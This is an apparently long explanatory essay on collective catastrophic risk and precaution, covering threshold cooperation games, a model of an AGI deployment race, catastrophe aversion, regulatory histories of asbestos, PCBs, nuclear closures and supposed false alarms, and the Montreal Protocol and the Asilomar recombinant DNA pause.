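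The researchers blame the failures on steadfast free riders, whom they call extortioners because other players had to cover for them. About 35% of the students gave less than the fair share of £20. In one group with four such players, the other two gave £40 and £28, and the group still reached its target. The label is rather harsh, since it includes anyone who gave £18. The link between extortioners and failure is also partly arithmetic, because a group of six can't miss the £120 target unless somebody gives less than £20. The players' consistency is better evidence. Their first-round choices predicted their totals fairly well, and low contributors gave about the same on average whether or not they faced interim losses.

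Talking seems to help more, though mainly by encouraging people who are already willing to cooperate. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, committed free riders ignored messages, but cooperative players who could communicate were less likely to give up when their group fell behind. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three players in each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing. The players who had kept their money continued to give less than the others. When players could announce their plans, groups avoided disaster much more often, because the richer players could promise to catch up and the poorer ones believed them.

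### Racing towards a shared loss

In these games, players decide how much to pay for safety. Rivals developing a dangerous technology must also decide when to release it, and waiting doesn't protect them if someone else releases it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do all the intellectual work people can. The first to deploy it is the leader, and the other is the follower.

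Let *V* be the value of the technology and *π* the probability that it is safe. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*. The leader also pays a cost *I*, and the follower receives a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so the size of *D* does not affect which is better. If *S* is below a half, leading is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

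Suppose *V* is 100, *π* is 80%, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, and the follower gets no benefit. The leader expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower expects −200. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed the technology. A player that ignored its rival would deploy only if *V* were above 262.5, and a planner who counted both players' losses would require more than 512.5. But a player that is sure its rival is about to deploy will deploy first whenever *V* is above 12.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 262.5 the "suicide region". A larger *D* widens this range because it raises only the upper limit.

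This result assumes that somebody will deploy the technology now. Suppose instead that a player thinks its rival will deploy with probability *q*, and that both get 0 if neither does. Waiting is then worth −200*q*, so deploying, which is worth −130, is better only if *q* is above 65%. If *D* is 10,000, *q* has to be above 96.5%. A larger catastrophe can therefore deter a player that thinks its rival might hold back. The comparison also leaves out a benefit of delay, which is that *π* rises as safety research continues, as Tan assumes.

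Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research organisation RAND, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a different model, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas a player already in a race should expect its rival to press ahead. The disagreement is therefore largely about what rivals believe about each other, which can't be settled mathematically.

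A player may also think its system is safer than its rival's. Both players may think this, though at most one can be right. If a player's own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's has a 70% chance, waiting is worth −300*q*, and deploying is better once *q* exceeds about 43%. Players who are very worried about catastrophe can then have the strongest reason to go first.

Tan considers several ways to make waiting rational. One is to give the loser a share of the prize, which would make coming second less frightening. With the numbers above, the share would have to be about 49% for the leader to wait as long as the planner would. A regulator could also require a deposit that the leader forfeits for deploying an unsafe system. For the leader to match the planner's decision, the deposit would have to be 2*D*, or 20 times the value of the technology in this example. Tan accepts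 that nobody could pay a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller deposits could still discourage reckless deployment, especially where the possible accidents are survivable.

Inspections could reassure each player that the other is far from finishing. Near the end of the race, however, a player that learns from an inspection that it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing, and doubts that voluntary pauses or small accidents would help much, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That seems too pessimistic about pauses, because *q* falls if each side can verify that the other has stopped. In the first example, waiting becomes rational once *q* falls below 65%.

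### One large disaster or many small ones

The players in all these models care only about their own payoffs. A government also has to decide how to value other people's lives, and some commentators think it should worry more about one accident that kills 1,000 people than about 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define *catastrophe aversion* as a preference for a narrower spread of possible losses with the same average. A catastrophe-averse official would choose a policy certain to kill one person over one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000. They also reviewed studies of how people choose and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

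An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) shows how unstable these preferences can be. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600. With one, 400 people would die, and with the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The expected number of deaths is the same, but 78% chose the gamble. When another group saw the same options described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. People may like the gamble in the first version because it offers a chance that nobody will die.

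Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Suppose an island has 100 inhabitants, and its officials must either let one particular person die or expose everyone to a 1% chance of dying together. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. A catastrophe-averse official would let the one person die, while an official who wanted to share the risk equally would expose everyone to the 1% chance.

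These findings weaken the argument that governments should give extra weight to large accidents because the public wants them to. They are much less relevant to ruin, because a country can recover from an accident that kills 1,000 people.

### From students to governments

Laboratory games make it easier to isolate causes. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only the range of the threshold, so they could be fairly confident that the range caused cooperation to collapse. Historians of climate negotiations can't run such a controlled comparison. Milinski and Innocenti defend the method on these grounds but acknowledge that such games can't show how important each factor is outside the laboratory. They still suggest that extortioners are in effect enforcing climate change, citing record emissions and temperatures in 2024. Many other factors could explain those records, including population growth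 and the price of alternatives to fossil fuels.

The games also leave out much of what makes catastrophic threats difficult. The players knew that the disaster was real, so their choices can't show how governments should treat a warning that may be a false alarm. Even the "uncertain" thresholds were cases of risk in the narrow sense, because players knew that every value in the range was equally likely. Nobody faced ruin either, since a student who lost only went home with less money than expected and could gamble or see what would happen without serious harm.

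Governments differ from students in ways that could make cooperation either easier or harder. They can negotiate for years, sign treaties and punish those who break them. But there are nearly 200 of them, with very unequal wealth and exposure to harm, and their leaders have to persuade voters to pay. The success rates in these experiments are therefore poor forecasts of what governments will do. The direction of an effect is more likely to hold for governments, especially when it has a clear explanation and appears in several experimental designs, as the effect of an uncertain threshold does.

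Firms have another reason to take risks, because their shareholders can't lose more than they invested. In the poker-chip game, this would be like capping one player's loss at €5 while everyone else could still lose €15. That player's break-even range would shrink from 15.8 chips to 5.3, so the player would have no financial reason to contribute even with the range of 145 to 155, where most players kept their pledges.

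## What the regulatory record shows about false alarms and missed warnings

Regulators have been deciding what to do about uncertain dangers for more than a century. They can make a mistake by restricting something that proves safe (a *false alarm*) or by failing to restrict something that proves harmful (a *missed warning*). Stricter regulators will have more false alarms and fewer missed warnings.

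Counting false alarms and missed warnings isn't enough to show whether regulators have been too cautious or too bold, because the right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a missed warning does *K* times as much harm as a false alarm, a restriction is worthwhile when the chance that the warning is true is above 1/(1 + *K*). That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, but only about 5% if a missed warning is 20 times as harmful. At that ratio, regulators could restrict up to 20 harmless products for every dangerous one without doing more harm than good.

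### Asbestos

The best-known collection of missed warnings is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2001. All 14 of its histories of well-known hazards are missed warnings.

Asbestos is the most striking case of a missed warning. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs, and that its particles looked jagged under a microscope, like glass. As Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos*, a London doctor soon afterwards saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now controlled the dust better. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

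In 1930 a British government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers with at least 20 years in the industry and in none with less than four. Parliament responded in 1931 with dust regulations that covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out people who used asbestos products, such as insulation workers. Inspectors brought two prosecutions under the regulations in 37 years.

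Asbestos takes 10 to 40 years to make people ill, which made it easy to put off doing more. Factories were gradually becoming less dusty, so a company could always say that its sick workers had fallen ill because of conditions that no longer existed. Nobody could disprove this for another few decades, and by then the company could make the same claim again. A pause of two or three years for research would have settled very little.

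Evidence linking asbestos to cancer then accumulated. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Five years later, doctors in South Africa traced 47 cases of mesothelioma and found earlier exposure to asbestos in all but two. Some of the patients had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children.

According to the Dutch estimate that Randall quotes, banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have saved 34,000 lives, about two-thirds of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. It would also have saved 41 billion of an expected 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which had an obvious interest in a large figure, and it doesn't appear to subtract the benefits of asbestos in those 28 years. Asbestos insulation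 slowed fires, and asbestos brake linings helped vehicles stop. But some American oil refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s, and there were substitutes for most uses by the 1970s, so the lost benefits were probably much smaller than the harm.

The delay is often counted from Deane's report, which is a little unfair to the early regulators, because Deane had found a danger in dusty workrooms and the obvious remedy was ventilation. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S* counts this way and puts the delay at 126 years for the United States. Most of the avoidable deaths in the Dutch estimate come from inaction after 1965. Randall describes the link with mesothelioma in the 1960s as likely but unproven, but according to Gee and Greenberg, most experts had accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused the disease. If they are right, ordinary risk management would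 also have called for drastic measures by then, and the governments that waited were ignoring good evidence.

The case for precaution is stronger in the earlier decades. If factories had controlled the dust properly before 1930 because of the lung damage, they would also have prevented many cancers that nobody yet suspected.

### PCBs

PCBs followed a similar course, but they spread around the world. There was some evidence in the 1930s that they damaged workers' livers. In 1944 a surgeon at the US Public Health Service published a finding of "liver damage in all series of experiments" on guinea pigs, rabbits and rats (Markowitz 2018, *From Industrial Toxins to Worldwide Pollutants*). Few policy-makers heard about the danger until the 1960s, when scientists found PCBs building up in the Baltic Sea food chain. Sweden began to restrict them in the 1970s, and the European Union adopted a plan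 in 1996 to get rid of the remaining stocks by 2010.

No one has produced a good estimate of what the delay cost. The chapter on PCBs in *Late lessons*, quoted in slides from ENSSER (2014), a European network of scientists, concludes that the total effects and costs "can only be guessed at". Americans had spent $50 billion cleaning up contaminated sites, but that figure excludes illness and costs in other countries. It also doesn't account for what electrical companies would have lost by giving up a liquid they valued because it didn't easily catch fire.

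PCBs are more relevant to collective catastrophic threats than asbestos is, because governments couldn't recall them after the ban. They were also a good candidate for a pause in the 1930s, because companies were making relatively little and the 1944 experiments show that a laboratory could detect at least some of the harm quickly.

The slides use PCBs to defend REACH, the European Union's law on testing chemicals. By their estimate, the law would cost €2 billion to €4 billion over ten years and pay for itself by preventing one similar disaster. If such a disaster costs €50 billion, REACH only has to lower the chance of one by 4 to 8 percentage points to break even. That seems achievable when companies already sell more than 30,000 substances that they have never tested, though the calculation leaves out the loss of any useful chemicals that the law keeps off the market.

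### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

When the European Environment Agency was preparing the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the editors asked industry representatives for cases in which a precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. The second volume (2013) therefore included *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, for which Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as overregulation. Most came from a few works by critics of environmental regulation.

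Hansen and Tickner counted a case as genuine only if it passed two tests. Regulators had to have taken action against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity didn't pose that risk. They relied on reviews by international scientific bodies where these existed. Their list of cases breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
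|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting against the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

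One of the four genuine false alarms was the US Department of Agriculture's decision in 1971 to have farmers plant more corn, because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as in the previous year. Another was a 1977 rule requiring a cancer warning on saccharin, after the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that seems not to operate in people. A third was the US Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to let companies sterilise food with radiation.

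In the fourth case, President Ford decided in 1976 to vaccinate the American population against swine flu. A virus resembling that of the 1918 pandemic had made twelve soldiers ill at one army base and killed one. No epidemic followed. After 40 million vaccinations, officials stopped the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. Governments spent roughly $125 million on the programme, and the resulting lawsuits probably cost another $100 million.

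The decision looks better without hindsight. Flu pandemics in 1957 and 1968 had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans and had cost $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Ford's budget was $135 million, so even without counting deaths, the vaccine was worth buying if it lowered the chance of another such pandemic by about 2 to 3.5 percentage points. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis could easily have supported it. The more serious mistake was probably how officials chose between remedies. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, which would have kept vaccination possible and spared people the side effects. Some officials feared that distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957, but they never properly discussed the idea at the meeting.

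The usual complaint about the precautionary principle is that it keeps useful products off the market. Only saccharin and food irradiation fit that complaint; swine flu and the corn disease have little to do with it. Saccharin stayed on sale with a label, but the mistake with irradiation lasted longer. Regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and gave no new approvals until the 1980s. By one American estimate, irradiating a tenth of all poultry would have saved up to $50 million a year.

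The regulation of nitrites is a good example of mitigation. Nitrites prevent botulism but can form substances that cause cancer. In 1978, instead of banning them, the Department of Agriculture made producers use less and add a form of vitamin C, which blocks the dangerous reaction. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the carcinogens.

### How much the count can bear

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their finding carries some weight because opponents of precaution chose the cases and presumably offered their best examples. But supporters of precaution then judged the cases, and several of their judgements depend on definitions.

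The 32 unresolved cases are the largest group. If all of them proved harmless and regulators had acted on every one, the number of genuine false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, more than the 28 real risks. That is very unlikely, but the true number could be well above 4. For example, this group includes genetically modified organisms, and the US National Academies' review three years later was largely reassuring about GM crops and human health.

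The definition also excludes alarms that did harm without any regulation. Fewer British children were vaccinated after a study of 12 children suggested that the MMR vaccine might cause autism, but this alarm doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine.

A regulation can be a mistake even when the risk is real. Hansen and Tickner class DDT and malaria as a real risk. But critics mostly complained that restrictions on the insecticide let more people die of malaria, and they could be right about that even if DDT does harm. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests. That damage shows the critics were wrong to call it harmless, but not whether the controls were worth their cost.

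### Steel's argument from history

Daniel Steel infers from this kind of evidence that governments have a systematic bias towards delay, since long and harmful delays seem to be much more common in the history of environmental policy than rash and costly regulations. On this view, the precautionary principle corrects that bias, and would make less sense in a society whose regulators were already too quick to act.

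An obvious objection is that people who favour precaution selected the evidence. The first *Late lessons* volume required well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood, so it selected hazards that had turned out to be real. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales*, a sceptical review, accepts that officials ignored well-founded warnings about asbestos but complains that people invoke the principle more often than they examine it. The second *Late lessons* volume was hardly neutral either. One of its last chapters, the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, says that much of the opposition to precaution comes from vested interests and from scientists who demand very strong evidence.

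Suppose that scientists issue 1,000 equally plausible warnings, that 20 are true, and that regulators ignore all of them. Historians will find 20 missed warnings and no regulation prompted by a false alarm, which looks like an overwhelming bias towards delay. But if the regulators had acted on every warning, they would have acted on 980 false alarms to avoid missing 20 true warnings. That would have been worthwhile only if missing a true warning did more than 49 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm. To find out whether regulators are biased, researchers would have to start with a list of warnings made before anyone knew which were true, and follow all of them. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale.

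Steel's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the count, because governments have a plausible reason to delay. As the European Environment Agency points out, prevention usually imposes immediate costs on identifiable people, while the harm from inaction comes later and is spread more widely. Asbestos manufacturers knew what a ban would cost them, but the people who would die of mesothelioma 40 years later couldn't lobby for one because they didn't know they would get the disease.

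Incentives can also favor too much caution. If an official approves a medicine that kills people, the victims' families will know whom to blame, but if the official delays one that would have saved as many, nobody can identify those who died waiting. Regulators of medicines may therefore be too cautious even if regulators of industrial pollution are too slow to act. The bias Steel describes is most plausible when an activity is already profitable and its victims are scattered or not yet born. Many collective threats fit this description, though decision-makers who expect to be among the victims have at least one good reason to take a warning seriously.

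### Is Europe more cautious than America?

One group of researchers did try to avoid choosing convenient examples, but they asked a different question, which was whether Europe regulates with more precaution than the United States. Many people believe it does. A common version of this view, found in The Regulatory Review, is that American rules were generally stricter between 1960 and 1990 and European rules have been stricter since. The usual evidence is a few famous disputes, such as those over GM food.

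Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, collected nearly 12,000 descriptions of risks from academic and official lists. They combined duplicates to get 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the rules were equal or they couldn't tell. Two researchers scored every risk separately and then agreed on a result. They also rated how confident they were, so that doubtful scores would count for less.

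The average over all risks and years was −0.02, or +0.04 with the confidence ratings, and neither is significantly different from zero. Other results were equally mixed:

- For 33 of the risks, the scores were equal throughout, though for 12 of these the researchers had found no regulations on either side.
- Europe was always stricter on 11 risks and the United States on 9.
- Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. The other 12 went back and forth or followed some more complicated pattern.

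European rules became slightly stricter relative to American rules after about 1990, equivalent to 3 to 6% of the risks changing from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. Part of this shift could be an illusion, because the American researchers found it harder to get information about old European regulations than about old American ones.

A later book by several of the same researchers reached a similar conclusion. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, summarise it as "occasional and selective" precaution on both sides. Having the precautionary principle in its treaties doesn't seem to have made the European Union noticeably more cautious across the board. Supporters could say that governments never applied the principle properly, and critics could say that their fears of it were exaggerated.

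The scores measure which side had stricter rules on paper. They don't account for enforcement, the size of each risk or whether the stricter side was right, so Europe and the United States could have been equally lax or equally overcautious. The study is most useful here as a warning against relying on famous cases. If a few disputes about food and chemicals can create the impression of a general difference between two continents, a few disasters could create the impression of a general bias towards delay.

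### What happened when reactors closed

Economists have better evidence about what particular precautions cost. After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down its other reactors and replaced most of their output with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, and by much less in regions that had relied less on nuclear power.

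Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these differences in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). They studied Japan's 21 largest cities, home to 28% of the population, and estimated how much the price increases reduced electricity use and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result. They concluded that the increases caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. This is slightly more than the 1,232 deaths they cite from the evacuation around the plant, and far more than the 130 deaths from radiation in one projection.

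The comparison isn't quite the right one, because closing other reactors couldn't save anybody from an accident that had already happened. The relevant benefit is the chance of preventing another. If the next accident would have killed about as many people as the first, including those who died in the evacuation, the closures would have prevented more deaths than they caused only if they prevented nearly one such accident in four years. That accident rate seems far too high for Japanese reactors. The case for closure would be stronger if the next accident were worse and near a large city, or if lost land and homes were counted. But the estimate of deaths from the closures covers only some of the country and leaves out deaths from burning more fossil fuel, so the true number may be higher.

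The estimate of 1,280 also depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed in Japan after the earthquake and tsunami. The government was asking people to save electricity, for instance, and some would have used less heating even at the old price. Comparing regions only partly solves this, because the appeals may have been strongest where the power shortages were worst.

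Germany is a cleaner test in some ways, because its own reactors had not had an accident. After Fukushima, the government immediately closed several of them and set closing dates for the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied the loss of roughly half of the country's nuclear capacity. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power plants to predict how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

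A 2019 working paper put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at about $12 billion a year, with over 70% of that coming from some 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. The estimate depends on the value economists place on a life, how many deaths they attribute to a given amount of pollution, and what Germany would otherwise have built. If the phase-out led companies to build wind and solar farms sooner, its long-run cost is lower than a comparison of existing plants suggests.

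Even at €3 billion a year, the closures are hard to justify by the risk of accidents. An American safety study from 1975, cited by Hansen and Tickner, put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year, or between 4% and 0.04% a year for ten reactors. To make the closures worthwhile, an avoided accident would have to cost at least €75 billion if the annual chance is 4%, and at least €7.5 trillion if it is 0.04%. Three Mile Island cost far less than either figure. An accident on the scale of Fukushima might cost more than €75 billion, but it is also much less likely.

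Hansen and Tickner don't count opposition to nuclear power as a false alarm, because they consider accidents, waste and high costs real problems. They also point out that American power companies were cancelling reactors for financial reasons before Three Mile Island. But Japan and Germany closed existing reactors, and their populations then breathed more coal smoke or heated their homes less. Taleb and colleagues said that governments should count the harm from whatever replaces a closed reactor. In Germany at least, that harm was probably larger than the danger the closures removed.

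These studies are strong evidence that a precaution against a real risk can kill people. They can't show how often this happens, because two closures after one accident aren't a random sample. The 14 missed warnings aren't a random sample either.

### Catastrophes missing from the record

Hardly any of these cases resembles a collective catastrophe. Of the 100 risks that Hammitt and colleagues drew at random, only one was in their "global" category, while eight concerned recreation. Asbestos may kill up to 400,000 Europeans, but it never threatened to end European society. Courts could award compensation, and other industries could pay taxes towards medical care. Regulators who had done too little in 1931 could do more in 1969 and ban the material in 1998, but they would have no chance to regulate again after a ruinous mistake.

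The average harm from past mistakes is also a poor guide when losses have fat tails. If one missed warning in 10,000 leads to a disaster worse than all the others combined, a sample of a few dozen cases will almost certainly not include it. The same is true of false alarms, because a government could ban a technology that would have prevented a catastrophe.

A mistake that ended civilisation could never appear in a history of regulation. Suppose people make 1,000 decisions that each carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation. They have a 37% chance of surviving them all, and if they do, their historians will find no fatal mistakes. Historians in a world where all the decisions were safe would also find none. People therefore can't use a count of past catastrophes to tell which of these worlds they live in.

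## Bans, limits and pauses in ozone protection and biology

The loss of the ozone layer is one of the few hazards regulated by governments that threatened everybody at once. Biologists have tried several times to stop research that might release something nobody could take back. They halted some work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and on altered flu viruses in 2012, and in 2024 they called on each other never to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. These four cases include a ban, gradual limits and several pauses.

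### Ozone: partial cuts that became a ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains how. CFCs drift in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting. When they reach the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone again and again because the reaction doesn't use it up. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it damages DNA and causes skin cancer.

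The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s, based on theory and laboratory work. Companies easily found other propellants, but they kept using CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents. In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. The lowest satellite reading had fallen from 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone) in 1979 to 124 in 1985. No model had predicted this, and scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, unusual winds or the sun was responsible.

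Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while researchers were still flying aircraft over Antarctica to find out. The treaty's preamble speaks of "precautionary measures", but the measures themselves were modest. Governments tightened them over the following years:

| Agreed | Main CFCs in industrial countries | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Freeze from 1989, then cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998 | Freeze on halons, used to fight fires, from 1992 |
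| 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out of halons by 2000, with some exemptions |
| 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Phase-out of halons by 1994; first limits on HCFCs, which had replaced some CFCs |
| 2007 | Already phased out | Faster phase-out of HCFCs |
| 2016 | Already phased out | Gradual cuts in HFCs, which had replaced CFCs and HCFCs |

Developing countries had longer, with a deadline of 2010 for CFCs.

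The original plan to halve production would not have stopped chlorine from building up. Suppose the air holds 20 million tons of a chemical that lasts 100 years on average, so about 200,000 tons break down each year. If factories release a million tons a year and then cut that in half, the air still gains 300,000 tons the next year. The total would keep rising toward 50 million tons. To stop the increase at once, factories would have to cut their releases by 80%.

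The treaty worked because governments could correct this mistake. They had agreed to review the cuts at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientists and technical experts. They could also speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list without waiting for each country to ratify a new agreement. By early 1988 the aircraft measurements and a review of worldwide data had convinced most scientists that CFCs were to blame. In March of that year DuPont, the largest producer, announced it would stop making them.

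The panels still do this work. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) describes a review by hundreds of experts under four co-chairs from Britain, the United States and Rwanda, with the full report due at the end of 2026. (NOAA is the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere.)

### Substitutes and their side effects

Most users of CFCs could switch fairly cheaply. Refrigerator makers moved to HCFCs, which do much less damage to ozone, and later to HFCs, which do none. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards with water, or to make boards that didn't need cleaning. Substitutes have been harder to find for some uses. Airlines still carry halon 1301 to put out fires because nothing else works well enough, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

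HFCs created a risk-risk trade-off because they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments responded by adding HFCs to the treaty in 2016. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius of warming by 2100. The trade-off was smaller than it looks because CFCs warm the planet too. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, reports an estimate that the original cuts will prevent up to 1 degree of warming by 2050.

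In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. This did not count any benefits to the climate. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, cutting its own would still have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits. If those figures were even roughly right, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would gain from acting whatever other countries did.

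Poorer countries had less to gain, so richer ones paid for part of their transition through the treaty's Multilateral Fund. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that governments agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of which is left over from earlier years.

The Montreal Protocol's benefits far exceeded its costs in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so its success doesn't show that governments need a separate precautionary principle. Supporters of the principle often present the treaty as its greatest success, and governments did act before scientists had explained the ozone hole. A rule of waiting for proof would have delayed the treaty somewhat.

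### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the secretariat's count. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old chemicals last so long, and the weather makes the recovery hard to see from one year to the next. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusually strong winds circling Antarctica, which trap the cold air in which ozone breaks down. The hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

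The estimated date of ozone recovery over Antarctica is now later. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the 2022 assessment's estimates for when ozone will return to its 1980 level: about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. In November 2026, NASA's estimate for Antarctica was the 2070s.

An exemption in the treaty could further delay the ozone layer's recovery. Governments exempted chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for other products, because they thought factories leaked only 0.5% of it and would need less over time. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports on a study that found use had risen by 163% between 2000 and 2024, with about 3.6% leaking. At current rates, the leaks could delay ozone recovery between the tropics and the poles by 6 to 11 years. In 2025, governments postponed a decision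 on feedstocks.

In 2009 a group led by NASA's Paul Newman simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, two-thirds of that world's ozone was gone. The simulation probably overstates what the treaty achieved, because governments would surely have acted once people began to get sunburned within minutes of going outdoors. But by then the air would have held decades' worth of chlorine that nobody could remove.

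Countries can also sometimes catch each other cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. But monitoring has gaps. Measured levels of the greenhouse gas HFC-23 are higher than countries' reported emissions would produce. Much of the global South lacks monitoring stations, and in November 2026 governments failed to agree on how to run new ones.

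### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer, although nobody had evidence that this would happen.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. They admitted their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting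 the following February.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, came to that meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to restart most of the work with safeguards matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would require better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. A few experiments would remain off limits. The halt had lasted seven months, and Berg later said that scientists had observed it universally.

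NIH turned these ideas into formal guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment and three levels for how much the bacteria had to be weakened. The guidelines applied only to NIH-funded researchers. Members of Congress proposed stricter laws that would have covered all researchers, but none passed. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them.

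Most of the evidence about the danger came after the halt ended. In 1977 a group of infectious disease specialists concluded that the weak laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists then exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. They reported in 1979 that the mice rarely became infected, and that the virus itself was far more dangerous than the bacteria carrying its DNA. NIH relaxed the guidelines that year and again over the next few years, until most experiments were exempt.

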